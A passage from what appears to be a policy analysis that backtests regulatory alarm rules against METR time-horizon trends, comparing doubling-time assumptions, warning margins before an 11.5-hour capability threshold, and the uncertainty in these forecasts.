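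| Doubling time assumed | Alarm with the January 2026 scores | Alarm with the scores published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | GPT-5, 182 days before | Claude Opus 4.5, 73 days before |
| 131 days | o3, 295 days before | Grok 4, 211 days before |

The 131-day trend also relies on hindsight, because it comes from the new tasks. On the old tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, with an interval of 129 to 211. At that rate, GPT-5's old score would have put the crossing 383 days away, less than three weeks outside the 12-month window, and the alarm would not have gone off until November 2025.

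Refitting the trend would have prevented most of this delay. On the old tasks, the best time horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 138 minutes for GPT-5 in 164 days, doubling every 126 days. At that pace, the crossing was about 290 days away, so the alarm would have come with GPT-5. Even waiting for a quarterly review on 1 October would have left the regulator 127 days of warning, compared with 73 under the 207-day trend.

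This refit uses only two models, so an error in either score could change the result considerably. With the January 2026 scores, the same calculation gives a doubling time of 89 days and predicts a crossing on 5 January 2026, a month before the actual crossing, but two-point forecasts will often be much less accurate. The refit also shows how the layers can support each other. Growth between the two models was 1.6 times as fast as the old trend on the 2025 scores and 2.3 times as fast on the January 2026 scores. A rate threshold of 1.5 times the baseline, which only requires the regulator to recalculate its margins, would have triggered on either set of scores, while a threshold of twice the baseline would have triggered only on the later set.

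The crossing date is also uncertain. Some of the alternative calculations suggest that Opus 4.6's time horizon was below 11.5 hours. If so, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model known to cross that threshold, 61 days later, and each warning was 61 days longer. The compute rows also depend on outside estimates, and developers might have planned different training runs if those thresholds had been law.

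Above all, the backtest covers only one history, in which growth sped up, and that favours rules that assume fast growth. If time horizons had doubled only every 400 days after GPT-5, the 207-day forecast would still have raised the alarm in August 2025, but the crossing would have come 22 months later. Companies would have finished their safeguards long before they needed them, and would probably have spent much of the remaining time asking the regulator to relax the rule.
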